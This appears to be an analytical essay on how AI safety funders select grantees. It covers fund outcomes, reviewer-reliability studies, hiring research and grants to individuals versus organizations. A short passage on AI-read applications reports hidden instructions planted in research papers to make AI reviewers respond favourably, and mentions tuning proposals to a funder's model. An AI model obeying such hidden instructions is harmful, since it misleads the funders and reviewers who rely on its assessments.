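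A reader of that report asked what share of people who had received career-transition grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. A manager replied that informal internal checks suggested such grants were often pretty useful. The manager hoped to share figures within a few months, and the fund planned to involve outside evaluators to reduce bias. Another reader said the success rate would affect how often they recommended independent research, and that they knew other grantmakers who wanted the figures.

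One of the fund's managers still had no success rate to offer when asking for donations in late 2024. The manager believed that many people working on existential risk owed a good part of their start to the fund, and suggested that readers search for the names of junior researchers they respected together with the fund's name. Such a search could find some successful people the fund had supported early on, but it would miss grantees who later left the field, so it can't show how often the grants worked.

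The August 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives no outcome figures either. In 2025 and 2026, no other AI safety funder appears to have published a follow-up of career-transition grants or independent researchers that gives both a sample size and a response rate. The response rate matters because successful grantees may be more likely to reply. If 40 of 100 former grantees answer a survey and 30 of those have research jobs, the funder could report a success rate of 75%, although the true rate might be as low as 30%.

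The Long-Term Future Fund did survey participants in one programme it supported, AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research together. In the fund's May 2021 report, Habryka said he had written to some past participants. Some reported very large benefits, and everyone he reached thought the camp had been at worst slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done with their time. He did not say how many people he had asked or how many had answered. He remained worried about the lack of mentoring, but the fund gave the camp another $85,000.

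### Which grantees the fund paid again

A second grant is better evidence than praise that a manager was satisfied, because it costs money. In the 2020 session, a questioner complained that few independent researchers seemed to get a second grant, and feared that people who couldn't live on grants would return to safer work in universities or established organizations.

Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew grants to people who made strong progress and for whom independent work was still the best option. He named two recent examples, Robert Miles and Joe Collman, both first funded in 2019. He expected that most grants would not be renewed, because many paid for a single project or a career change.

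The fund also held renewals to a higher standard. It was willing to back a project that would probably fail, but not to fund it again once it clearly had. Gleave thought the fund's willingness to take such risks was useful because employers are reluctant to take similar ones. Firing people damages morale and trial periods take supervisors' time, so an organization may turn down somebody who could be either excellent or a disappointment. After some months on a grant, that person has work to show an employer.

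A low renewal rate could be a good sign if grants are meant to lead to jobs. Grantees who never came back may have found jobs, finished what they set out to do or given up, and the fund's critics and managers could disagree about which. The renewal rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so the fund would have had to ask former grantees what they did next.

Habryka shared the questioner's worry and said the fund had no great solution. Gleave was wary of long independent projects and would rather have helped organizations grow so they could mentor more people. Another participant answered that the founders of the first AI safety organizations had no such mentors. That is true of the founders who succeeded, but nobody has counted the people who tried to work alone at the time and gave up.

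At least four of the grants in the May 2021 report, totaling about $232,000, went to individuals the fund had paid before. These grants show what managers accepted as evidence of success.

Tegan McCaslin received a third grant, of $80,401, to continue independent research on forecasting AI. The earlier grants had produced a report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Guest manager Daniel Eth thought both addressed important and neglected questions, although they relied on very little data. He also thought her work had received less attention than it deserved, partly because independent researchers lack colleagues who share their work. He was unsure whether working alone was her best option and advised her to share unfinished work more widely.

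Alexander Turner also received a third grant, of $30,000, for research on how to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. In 2019, Habryka had doubted that this approach would lead to much and had relied on other researchers' enthusiasm. Two years later he was still sceptical, but Turner's results had made him more open to it, and several people had told him the work had changed their thinking.

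An anonymous doctoral student at Oxford received $41,869, mainly for things that would save working time, such as office equipment and a cleaner. Since the first grant, the student had published at a leading machine learning conference and shared first authorship of a paper in *Science* on government measures against COVID-19. That is an outstanding record by most universities' standards, but Gleave's main concern was that none of it directly helped with the long-term future. He thought there was about a 25% chance that the student would not move to more relevant work within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened.

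The evidence was weakest for David Manheim, who received $80,000 for a group studying how the risks from AI relate to each other. Habryka wrote that he had seen nothing since Manheim's earlier grant to contradict his good opinion of him. This is a less demanding test than the one McCaslin passed, because a manager too busy to follow someone's work would also see nothing to contradict a good opinion.

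Turner and the Oxford student were working towards doctorates, so they had a university's support. McCaslin, Miles and Collman are closer to the independent researchers the complaint was about. The managers praised their work, but these three were chosen because the fund paid them again, so their results can't show how its other independent grantees fared.

### Long-term funding for proven scientists

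In the same report, guest manager Evan Hubinger argued that researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", meaning the fund would support them even when their current project didn't excite the managers. He made this case for John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Four of the six managers gave Wentworth's $35,000 grant the highest possible score.

The best-known evidence for funding individuals comes from biomedical science. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US research charity, appointed investigators for renewable five-year terms and let them choose what to study. Its first review was lenient. Their peers relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health, whose standard grants paid for a project specified in advance, usually for three to five years, and were hard to renew without early results.

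*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely the institute had been to appoint them, gave the most weight to prizewinners who closely resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's output changed after the time of appointment.

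The appointments increased the number of papers the investigators published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The investigators also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. One would expect both more successes and more failures from people who feel free to take risks.

The institute's selectors may have seen promise that the scientists' publication records didn't show, in which case the investigators would have done better anyway. Investigators also received generous funding and prestige along with their freedom, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of long terms.

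Even if freedom explains most of the difference, these scientists were very unlike the typical applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund. They had already proved themselves, and they ran university laboratories with students, equipment and colleagues. The study supports giving such people long, flexible grants, but it doesn't show that a newcomer with no employer will do well on $40,000 for six months.

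The two funders also tolerated failure at different stages. The institute was very selective at the start and forgiving at the first renewal, while the fund took chances on newcomers and became stricter when they returned. The fund's policy makes sense for newcomers, because a first grant is partly a test of their ability. But a researcher who expects a strict review after six months has a reason to choose a project that will show results by then. Hubinger's proposal would bring the fund closer to the institute's approach for people who had already passed that first test.

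### The missing comparison

Adverse selection concerns who applies, so it can't be detected from the results of funded people alone. Good results could come from a strong applicant pool or from careful choices in a weak one. Two further comparisons would help, for somewhat different purposes.

The first comparison is between applicants who scored just above a fund's bar and those who scored just below it. When the Long-Term Future Fund required an average score of 2.5, applicants at 2.6 and 2.4 were probably about equally promising, so a large difference between such groups two years later would mostly be due to the grants. If the refused applicants did just as well, perhaps because they found jobs or other funding, the grants had made little difference. This comparison would show what borderline grants achieve, but not whether a fund's applicants are worse than the people who apply to organizations.

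To test for adverse selection, someone would have to compare grantees with new employees of research organizations who had similar experience when they started, using the same measures of later work. The employees get supervision, so if they did better, the reason might be their managers rather than their ability. An organization could partly separate the two by comparing former grantees on its staff with its other recruits, since both would have the same managers, but it would have hired only the grantees who impressed it, so they might not be typical of grantees in general.

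In November 2022 the fund raised its bar to a level that 28% of its earlier grants that year would have missed. At about 20 grants a month, those grants went to between 50 and 60 grantees. Another test would compare these grantees with later applicants who also scored between 2.0 and 2.5 but whom the fund refused. With groups this small, only a large difference would stand out from chance, such as 50% of the funded group working in AI safety against 30% of the refused group. FTX's collapse in November 2022 would also distort the result, because the refused group had fewer other funders to turn to.

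No AI safety funder appears to have published either comparison, although the Long-Term Future Fund had the scores it needed for the first. The outcomes would be harder to collect, because refused applicants don't have to report their progress to the fund and have little reason to answer its questions. Even for funded applicants, Sempere's searches turned up very little about six of the 23 grants, although the fund had publicly explained why it made them.

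## What experiments show about judging proposals

AI safety funders do not appear to have tested whether two of their managers would choose the same applicants. Science funders and academic conferences have run such tests, usually by having several people judge the same work independently. Their results give some idea of how much a fund would gain if its managers had more time.

### Several reviewers for one proposal

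The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on scientists' scores to choose among applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers score 25 real applications, all of which NIH had funded, some at the first attempt and the rest after revision. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than between reviewers. The researchers estimated it at zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14.

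*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent in how the strengths and weaknesses they listed related to the score they gave. But three weaknesses might mean a much lower score from one reviewer than from another.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that all 25 applications had been good enough to win funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%. The same amount of reviewer error makes applications harder to rank when they are close in quality. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 in 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from another biomedical programme, which covered the whole range of quality. They also showed that with only a few reviewers per application, estimated reliability can be zero when the true value is higher. So reviewers can tell good applications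 from bad ones, even if they disagree about which of the good ones are best.

A single reviewer's score is a weak guide to a proposal's quality. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 at the National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging independent scores helps because some errors cancel out. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

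| Reviewers | If *r* is 0.17 | If *r* is 0.26 | If *r* is 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application, more than most funders could manage. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation in which four reviewers was the ideal number, though its authors thought this would be hard to achieve even at NIH. The second reviewer improves reliability more than any later one. If the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were like the Austrian reviewers, adding a second full reading to the usual one might have raised reliability from 0.26 to 0.41, but it would have nearly doubled the reviewing time.

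Giving the same reader more time seems to help less. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, some by reviewers assigned to study the application in depth and some by ordinary panel members. The in-depth reviewers disagreed only slightly less than the panel members. Outside experts, whom the researchers had expected to agree more, disagreed somewhat more. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsher or more generous than others, so a fund could not remove much of it by adjusting for how harsh or generous each manager is.

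This evidence is indirect because the Norwegian funders chose which reviewers read which proposals, and nobody randomly gave some reviewers twice as long as others. Haste may make reviews somewhat worse. At one machine learning conference, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, more generous and less confident, but the organizers had too few late reviews to tell whether they made decisions less consistent.

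Discussion also has a mixed record. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement among NIH-style reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Bergal wanted more discussion at the Long-Term Future Fund. That would probably have made its managers agree more, though another group of managers might have agreed on different applicants. Discussion still helps when one person knows something the others don't, such as why an applicant left their last job.

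### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two independent committees judge the same tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 23% disagreement in the second experiment, which covered 882 papers. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%.

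Researchers were shocked that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This figure is higher than the 23% disagreement rate, though both describe the same decisions, because both committees rejected most papers and the disagreements were concentrated among the few that either one accepted. Many of the disputed papers could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted cases that committees had marked as borderline as agreements, the disagreement rate fell to 16%.

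Being more selective made the choice more arbitrary. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers its committees singled out for special presentation, about 3% of the total, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

We can use these results to check the invented review used earlier, which passed 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. Two such reviews with independent errors would each approve 380 of 1,000 applicants, and both would approve 220 of the same people. Each review would therefore reject about 42% of the other's choices, compared with 62% if the choices were random. That is about a third less disagreement than chance would produce, much the same as at NeurIPS. If consistency is a fair guide to accuracy, a fund that reviews as well as a large conference might make roughly as many mistakes as the review in that example.

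Agreement between committees may not mean that they choose well. Two committees that both counted a paper's references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Among rejected papers, better scores were weakly correlated with more citations (0.22). Among accepted papers, there was no significant correlation. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognizing strong ones. The difference in correlations may arise partly because accepted papers vary less in quality, which is the problem Erosheva and colleagues raised.

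In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

There is a hint of this within AI safety. MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with research mentors, who choose their own participants. A commenter involved in running it wrote, under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, that mentors rarely compete for the same top picks, and that participants had repeatedly done better or worse than the organizers expected. Mentors with different projects need different people, so their differing picks don't purely reflect disagreement about ability. Still, they suggest a single ranking of applicants would leave out a lot.

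### Whether scores predict results

The strongest evidence in favor of grant reviewers comes from a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 research grants that NIH made between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each scientist's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and, their estimates imply, about 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers therefore added information that a CV doesn't contain, and they were somewhat better at predicting the biggest successes than the number of papers a grant would produce.

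In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analyzed only the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores in the top 20 percentiles. They argued that NIH now has to choose among applications in this range, since it seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. If NIH had money for only half of them and chose by score, a grant in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH chose at random. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

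The two analyses are consistent. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, which is easy to detect across 130,000 grants but very hard to see when comparing two. That difference matters to NIH, which makes thousands of grants a year, but a small fund can learn very little from one borderline applicant's score. Li and Agha also adjusted for the year of each award, which Fang and colleagues could not do. Both analyses covered only funded grants, so neither could show what reviewers missed when they refused someone.

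### Where more reading pays

If reviewers agree mainly on which applications are weak, a fund can reject those quickly. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that the National Science Foundation introduced short preliminary proposals in some programmes in 2012 and turned down about 75% at that stage. In an Australian trial described in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, two simplified panels spent under four hours per proposal and reached the same decision as the official process 72% to 74% of the time, at an estimated saving of 34% to 78%. The two full NeurIPS committees agreed with each other 77% of the time, so the Australian funder might have seen much of this disagreement even if it had repeated its full process.

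Extra reading is worth less when an applicant is close to the funding bar. Suppose an applicant who wants $40,000 is equally likely to be worth 1.2 times the bar or 0.8 times the bar. On average, the fund does equally well by funding or refusing the applicant. A perfect further review would be worth $4,000, because half the time it would lead to a grant worth $8,000 more than its cost. But a review that passes 58% of the better applicants and 42% of the worse ones, as in Fang and colleagues' calculation, would be worth only $640. At the $60 to $120 an hour the Long-Term Future Fund later offered its chair, $640 pays for 5 to 11 hours. Habryka thought strangers needed 5 to 10 hours of extra vetting, so vetting this applicant would roughly break even.

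The result is very different if the applicant is equally likely to be worth three times the bar or to do as much harm as a project at the bar does good. The same unreliable review is then worth $6,400. A fund should therefore spend its spare hours on the applicants whose value is most uncertain, who are not always those with scores closest to the bar. How managers use those hours also matters. The NIH figures describe scientists scoring a document, but a call to a former colleague can turn up facts that rereading the document would not, as happened in several of Zhang's cases.

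### Drawing lots near the bar

Fang and colleagues proposed that NIH identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them at random or according to its programme priorities. Pier's team suggested a similar "modified lottery". Reviewers would still reject weak applications, but they would stop spending time on distinctions they can't make reliably. A lottery also gives an unfashionable project the same chance as a fashionable one that also passed the first stage.

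The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research ideas. Assessors check that each proposal is viable and could transform its field, and the council then draws winners at random from those that qualify. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% favoured the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, while 40% favoured using one for other kinds of grant and 37% opposed it. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application. Only 39% of those invited took part, and previous winners were more enthusiastic, so true support may be lower. The survey also didn't measure whether the lottery chose better or worse research.

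For AI safety funders, the greatest benefit of a lottery might be what they would learn from it. Following up its winners and losers would be more informative than comparing applicants just above and just below the bar, because chance alone would decide who got a grant.

A lottery's main drawback is that it may attract weaker applicants, as noisy reviews do in Adda and Ottaviani's model. This effect would be small if the lottery were confined to a narrow band of scores, but a lottery open to everyone who passed a quick screen could attract many more applications. A lottery would also remove the advantage that the Long-Term Future Fund gave to projects with split votes and one enthusiastic backer.

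### Applications that AI writes

Language models make a written application a weaker signal of ability, because anyone can now produce fluent text that fits the funder's stated priorities.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short jobs. Before language models were widely available, employers would pay noticeably more for a worker whose letter closely addressed the job, but afterwards they would not. They then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from letters. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation assumes letters have lost all their value, these estimates are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of what has already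 happened.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a platform that gave workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the platform introduced the tool, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 51%. Employers gave more attention to workers' histories.

Grantmakers would probably react the same way and rely more on past work, which Sempere had considered a good guide to results. Experienced applicants would benefit, while newcomers would lose one of their few ways to stand out. The Long-Term Future Fund's short form left little room for polish, so the fund had less to lose than a funder that asks for 12 pages. A short work test or a conversation about the project would still show whether the applicant understands it, but part-time managers didn't have time for either.

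AI can also increase the number of applications. In July 2025 NIH announced a limit of six applications per lead investigator per calendar year, and said that one investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas. A cap like this limits how many applications one person can send, but a fund that pays individuals is more likely to have trouble with many people each sending one application they would not otherwise have written, which the cap does not prevent.

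Scott Alexander's grants programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable. He also thought a few applicants had "LLM psychosis", a popular name for delusions developed in long conversations with a language model. Such applicants can send long, fluent proposals about AI, and a reader without technical knowledge may need time to see that the proposals have no substance.

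### Applications that AI reads

An AI model can read every application on the day it arrives, which would save funders some work. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes one funder's attempt to use AI in its decisions, and says that funders sometimes receive more than 100 proposals for each award. But tests on proposals have only just begun, and most of the evidence on agreement comes from tests on scientific papers.

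In late 2025 Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that their AI reviewer's scores for machine learning papers had a correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's scores. The correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.41. By this measure the AI was as good as another person, but that is a low standard because people agree so little. The similar correlations also don't show that the AI and the humans were right about the same papers.

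Several AI reviewers are less useful than several people because their opinions are more alike. In a comparison from May 2026, two AI reviewers' comments overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. The AI reviewers also shared weaknesses that the humans lacked, including patchy knowledge of specialist subfields and a tendency to be too harsh about minor issues. The formula for averaging reviewers assumes that their errors are independent, so a fund that ran the same model five times would gain much less than the table suggests. Different funders using the same model would also share its mistakes.

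Applicants can adapt to a model more easily than to a panel. Someone who knows or guesses which model a funder uses can run 20 drafts through it and send the one with the highest score. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions for AI reviewers to respond favourably in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. A funder can strip out invisible text, but it can't easily detect an honest-looking proposal that has been tuned to score well with the model. The danger is smaller if the funder uses the model only to find missing information or suggest questions, and a person makes the decision.

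Alexander has started with a different part of the problem, what a grantmaker should value. In *Open Thread 343* he asked readers with AI safety experience to value goods such as a new AI journalist or a year's funding for a think tank, using as the unit one more technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. From the 50 usable replies he calculated a median value of $125,000 per researcher, but individual answers ranged so widely that he recommended the results only as a very rough starting point. Separating respondents by technical or policy background, or giving more weight to those he trusted, made little difference.

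One commenter found the answers on policy implausible because they implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. Others replied that "five percentage points" was too vague to value, although Alexander had defined it. No amount of reviewing time would settle disagreements of this sort, because two managers who agree on exactly what a project will achieve can still score it differently if one cares more about policy.

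In 2026 Alexander was working on a larger version, with about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety, hoping to model and perhaps one day automate parts of AI grantmaking. He asked volunteers to give their own values and then, in a second survey, to predict his. Volunteers who can predict his answers but give different ones themselves disagree with him about values. If they can't predict his answers, some of the variation is probably noise in how people choose numbers. Neither survey tests whether a model would make the same grants as he does, and he would need past applications and decisions to test that. If the weights in such a model were published, applicants could see and dispute them, but they would also learn which accomplishments to promise.

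## How organizations select and supervise researchers

A research organization can learn more about a candidate than a proposal contains. It can set a work test, such as reproducing a published result in two days. It can also interview the candidate several times, speak to referees and start with a three-month trial. After that, a manager sees how the person handles a failed experiment, and can move them to a better project or dismiss them. A fund manager with enough time could also set a test or call a referee, but once the grant begins, the fund mostly sees what the grantee chooses to send.

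Organizations can address adverse selection through tests, interviews, trials and dismissals, which affect who does the work. Advice and redirection don't address it because they affect only how well a given person does the work.

### How well hiring methods predict performance

Psychologists measure a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated the validity of the common methods from decades of studies in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. The table uses the figures from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The third column converts each validity into the chance that the higher-scoring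 of two candidates will be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | Validity | Chance that the higher scorer does better | Validity exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% | 0.21 |
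| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 60% | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 52% | −0.07 |

Employers who combine methods do a little better. Across all combinations of five common methods, the average validity was 0.47, which corresponds to 66%.

These figures are lower than those employers had relied on since 1998, when the standard estimate for work samples was 0.54. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier researchers had taken large adjustments from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing staff, where this narrowing of scores is usually small. About 80% of the studies were of existing staff.

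Even the best hiring methods therefore leave a lot to chance. Scores from National Institutes of Health reviewers gave a 58% chance on a similar measure, though those reviewers had the harder task of separating grants that were all in the top fifth. A fund manager who already talks to applicants for half an hour could adopt the most valid method in the table with little extra time, by asking every applicant the same questions and scoring the answers.

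The research is a limited guide to hiring AI safety researchers because it covers ordinary jobs, and predicting who will be a reliable employee may be easier than predicting who will have an important idea. Work samples and knowledge tests also don't suit people who will learn the job after they start, such as most applicants for career-transition grants. The table has no figure for reference checks, which fund managers and employers both use.

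An employer may gain as much from being selective as from judging applicants accurately. If an organization hires the top 5% of its applicants by a score with a validity of 0.47, its recruits will on average perform almost one standard deviation better than the average applicant. A fund that uses an equally good score but accepts 30% of applicants gains only about half a standard deviation. With a validity of 0.19 and the same acceptance rate, it gains about a fifth. A fund could therefore reduce the apparent advantage of organizations by accepting fewer people, but it would also support fewer good researchers.

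### What employers learn on the job

Employers also learn about people by working with them. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) followed the wages of 2,976 young American men who had taken a military aptitude test. The researchers knew the test scores and assumed that employers did not. Among men with the same schooling, a score one standard deviation higher made almost no difference to wages at the start of a career, but raised them by about 7% after ten years. Over the same period, the gain from an extra year of schooling fell from about 8% to 6%. Employers seem to judge people by their education at first, then rely more on what they observe of their work. The effect of the test score could also have grown because the ablest workers received more training, but that would not easily explain why schooling came to matter less.

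This learning is useful but takes time. Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that employers' initial errors about workers fall by half within three years. If the errors shrink at a constant proportional rate, they fall by only about 11% in the first six months. A manager probably learns more than that in the first months with a researcher, but a short trial is unlikely to establish how good someone will become.

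A worker's current employer learns much more about them than outsiders do. Kahn (2013), in *Asymmetric Information between Employers*, gives the example of a professor who knows which research assistant had the important ideas, while readers of the paper see only a line of thanks. She estimated that outside firms reduce their errors about a worker by about a third as much as the current employer does in the same period. A fund considering someone who has just left a research group is in the position of an outside firm, so a call to the group's leader may be more informative than several hours spent on the proposal.

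Kahn also found that outsiders learn more about people whose jobs involve communicating outside the firm. A fund may find it easier to judge an independent researcher who regularly posts unfinished work online than someone who spent two years on a team's internal projects.

There may also be less to learn about graduates. Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo (2010), in *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital*, found that the labour market judges college graduates' ability almost perfectly from the start, but learns about high school graduates gradually. Most applicants for research grants have degrees, so the long period of learning in Altonji and Pierret's data supports organizations less than it first appears. Organizations may still have an advantage in judging research itself, because ability in this research means what an aptitude test measures, and a fund can be sure that a graduate is clever without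 knowing whether they can choose a good research question.

#### Better people or better managers

Suppose two equally able engineers start on the same day, one on a stipend and the other at a nonprofit. After two months, both have chosen unproductive research questions. The manager at the nonprofit notices and suggests a different one, while the engineer on the stipend continues for another four months. Supervision gives the nonprofit better work, even though the engineer it chose is no more able.

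Supervision mainly deals with moral hazard and inexperience, though it also deters the "grifters" Habryka worried about. A funder who believes that independent researchers do badly because nobody supervises them could therefore keep choosing individuals and also pay for mentors.

Supervisors can also steer researchers towards work the funder dislikes. In an online debate about funding individuals, one participant said that many in AI alignment believe most people do worse research on their own. Another replied that organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but that some had turned alignment researchers towards making AI more capable. This person thought most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organizations, although many people working alone never became established. Neither offered data. If the second person is right, independent researchers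 produce more failures and more exceptional work, but their typical result is worse than that of researchers in organizations. The better choice then depends on how much a funder values rare successes.

### One million dollars spent two ways

Delegating vetting to an organization saves the funder time, but it doesn't reduce the total time spent checking people. A hypothetical funder with $1 million could make 20 grants of $50,000, each for six months of research, or give all of it to an organization that will hire eight people for a year at $125,000 each, including overhead.

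At a 30% acceptance rate, a funder must review about 67 applications to make 20 grants, which takes about 200 hours at three hours each. If it instead funds an organization, it might spend 40 hours examining that organization, which might then spend 100 hours on each hire, including the time spent on candidates it rejects.

| | Twenty individual grants | One organization |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years of research | 10 | 8 |
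| Funder's hours | 200 | 40 |
| Organization's hours | 0 | 800 |
| Total hours of checking per person paid | 10 | 105 |
| Funder's hours per person-year | 20 | 5 |

The funder saves 160 hours, worth about $10,000 to $19,000 at the $60 to $120 an hour used earlier for a fund chair. The organization spends 800 hours on hiring, which costs $48,000 to $96,000 at the same rate. The funder pays for this hiring through the organization's overhead, which is one reason the same money buys two fewer person-years than it would as individual grants. To match those grants, the organization's researchers would have to achieve 25% more per year, through better selection, better supervision or both.

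The gap in checking narrows if researchers stay at the organization. Over three years, checking averages 38 hours per person-year if the funder spends 40 hours on the organization every year. Individual grants would still take 20 hours per person-year if the fund ran the same process every six months, and fewer if renewals were quick to assess.

The example also overstates how much time the funder saves by backing an organization. The 200 hours include time spent on individuals the funder refused, but the 40 hours exclude time spent on any organizations it refused. If the funder examined three organizations for every one it backed, it would spend 120 hours and save only 80.

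If good evaluators are scarcer than money, moving evaluation elsewhere may make sense even if it is expensive. However, an organization's senior researchers may be the same people a fund would like to employ as evaluators. In that case, 800 hours of hiring take specialists away from research, and their hourly wage understates the value of that lost time.

### Limits on what organizations can absorb

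An organization can't always use the money to hire eight people. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, Gleave estimated that most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. At those rates, an organization would already need 27 to 80 staff to add eight in a year. More applicants would let it choose better people but not hire more of them.

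Gleave saw grants to individuals partly as a way to support talented people until organizations could take them on. His median guess was that organizations' growth would overtake the supply of new people within three to seven years, and he expected the share of the fund's grants going to individuals to fall eventually. Others at the fund were keener on independent research as a long-term arrangement.

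Another participant thought some organizations could grow much faster, particularly if they relied more on engineering or marketing than on experienced researchers. The participant said that a lack of large funders at the time encouraged founders to build organizations that worked well when small. Gleave agreed that growth rates vary but thought research was especially hard to expand because people learn it by apprenticeship. By contrast, a technology start-up can double in size because its recruits already know how to program. He doubted that better use of senior researchers' time would more than double how fast research groups could grow.

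These were guesses from 2020, and the field has since grown much larger. But in 2026 Muehlhauser still thought that some groups could not use more money well enough. The number of experienced supervisors limits growth, and more money does not raise that number quickly.

Organizations also choose people who suit their own plans. A lab that studies the inner workings of AI models has no reason to hire someone with a good idea about international treaties. If several labs share an agenda, a funder that supports only those labs will miss anyone who works on something else, however carefully each lab recruits.

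A mistake about an organization also affects more money. Suppose a funder has a 63% chance of being right about any applicant, as in the earlier example of an unscreened pool. About 13 of 20 individual grants would be good, and the number would rarely fall below eight if the errors are independent. If the whole $1 million goes to a single organization, there is a 37% chance that the funder has misjudged it. The average result is the same, so a funder with many such grants can accept the risk, but a small fund may have only one or two. Ending the grant is also harder when eight people would lose their jobs.

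### Why organizations are hard to judge

Two public critiques from 2023 show that assessing an AI safety organization takes a lot of work and may still produce little agreement. An anonymous group called Omega published them under the title *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The group included a junior technical safety researcher and another with more than four years' experience. The group thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and told readers not to assume they were unbiased.

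Their first subject was Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 to do technical research on AI safety. *Critiques of Redwood Research*, a summary post, lists a lack of senior machine learning staff first among the four main criticisms. The critics also reported that Redwood had changed its research agenda several times and grown quickly before losing around ten people through layoffs and departures. It then had ten researchers, including some on trial.

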